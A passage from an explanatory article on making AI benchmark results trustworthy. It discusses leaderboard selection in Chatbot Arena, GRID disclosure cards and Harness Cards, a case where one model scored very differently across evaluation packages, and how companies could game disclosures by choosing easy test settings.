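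Trying many versions is a normal part of developing a product, and the best of them may really be better. A company could remove the luck from its score by submitting the chosen version again and counting only the new votes. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. The paper discloses that some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

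"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena make every submitted score permanent and public, cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time, and publish a full list of removed models. The Arena had officially retired 47 of 243 public models, but 205 had in practice disappeared from the voting without notice. The recommendations on publishing scores and removals apply equally well to prompts, because a tester who publishes every condition, including the failed ones, leaves little room for selection.

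#### Disclosure cards

Li and colleagues propose a one-page form, the GRID card, to accompany a score. It has six parts:

- the exact settings, including the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the scoring method and an identifier for the model's weights;
- the score under those settings;
- the lowest, average and highest scores over a named set of other settings;
- how often the model would pass or fail a threshold that someone else has set;
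- the average Kendall's tau over a stated list of models, with the rule for including them;
- a list of everything the testers did not vary.

For agents, Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest a Harness Card that describes the scaffold in more detail, including its tools, its step limit, how it shortens long histories, when it retries and which actions need human approval.

Listing the settings doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with the same nominal settings in three popular evaluation packages. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. Each package drew its own sample of 300 questions, but sampling alone can't produce gaps of this size. The packages also presented the options differently, and one compared the probabilities of full answers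 while another compared those of single letters. A card should therefore name the package and its version, and two systems tested in different packages are not comparable even if their cards otherwise match.

Li and colleagues admit that a company can game their card by choosing which other settings to include. A system that does badly with long reasoning will look stable if every prompt on the card asks for a short answer. They suggest that someone other than the company making the claim should control a version for regulators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar weakness, since a developer that picks its own test conditions can pick easy ones.

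Fixing the list of settings before testing is a partial remedy. Li and colleagues recorded their rules for including settings in a version-controlled file, so that any later edit would be visible, and cited a source for most of the settings. But a list fixed in advance can still be biased. When two companies dispute a ranking, each could choose half of the settings, and an independent tester could run them all.
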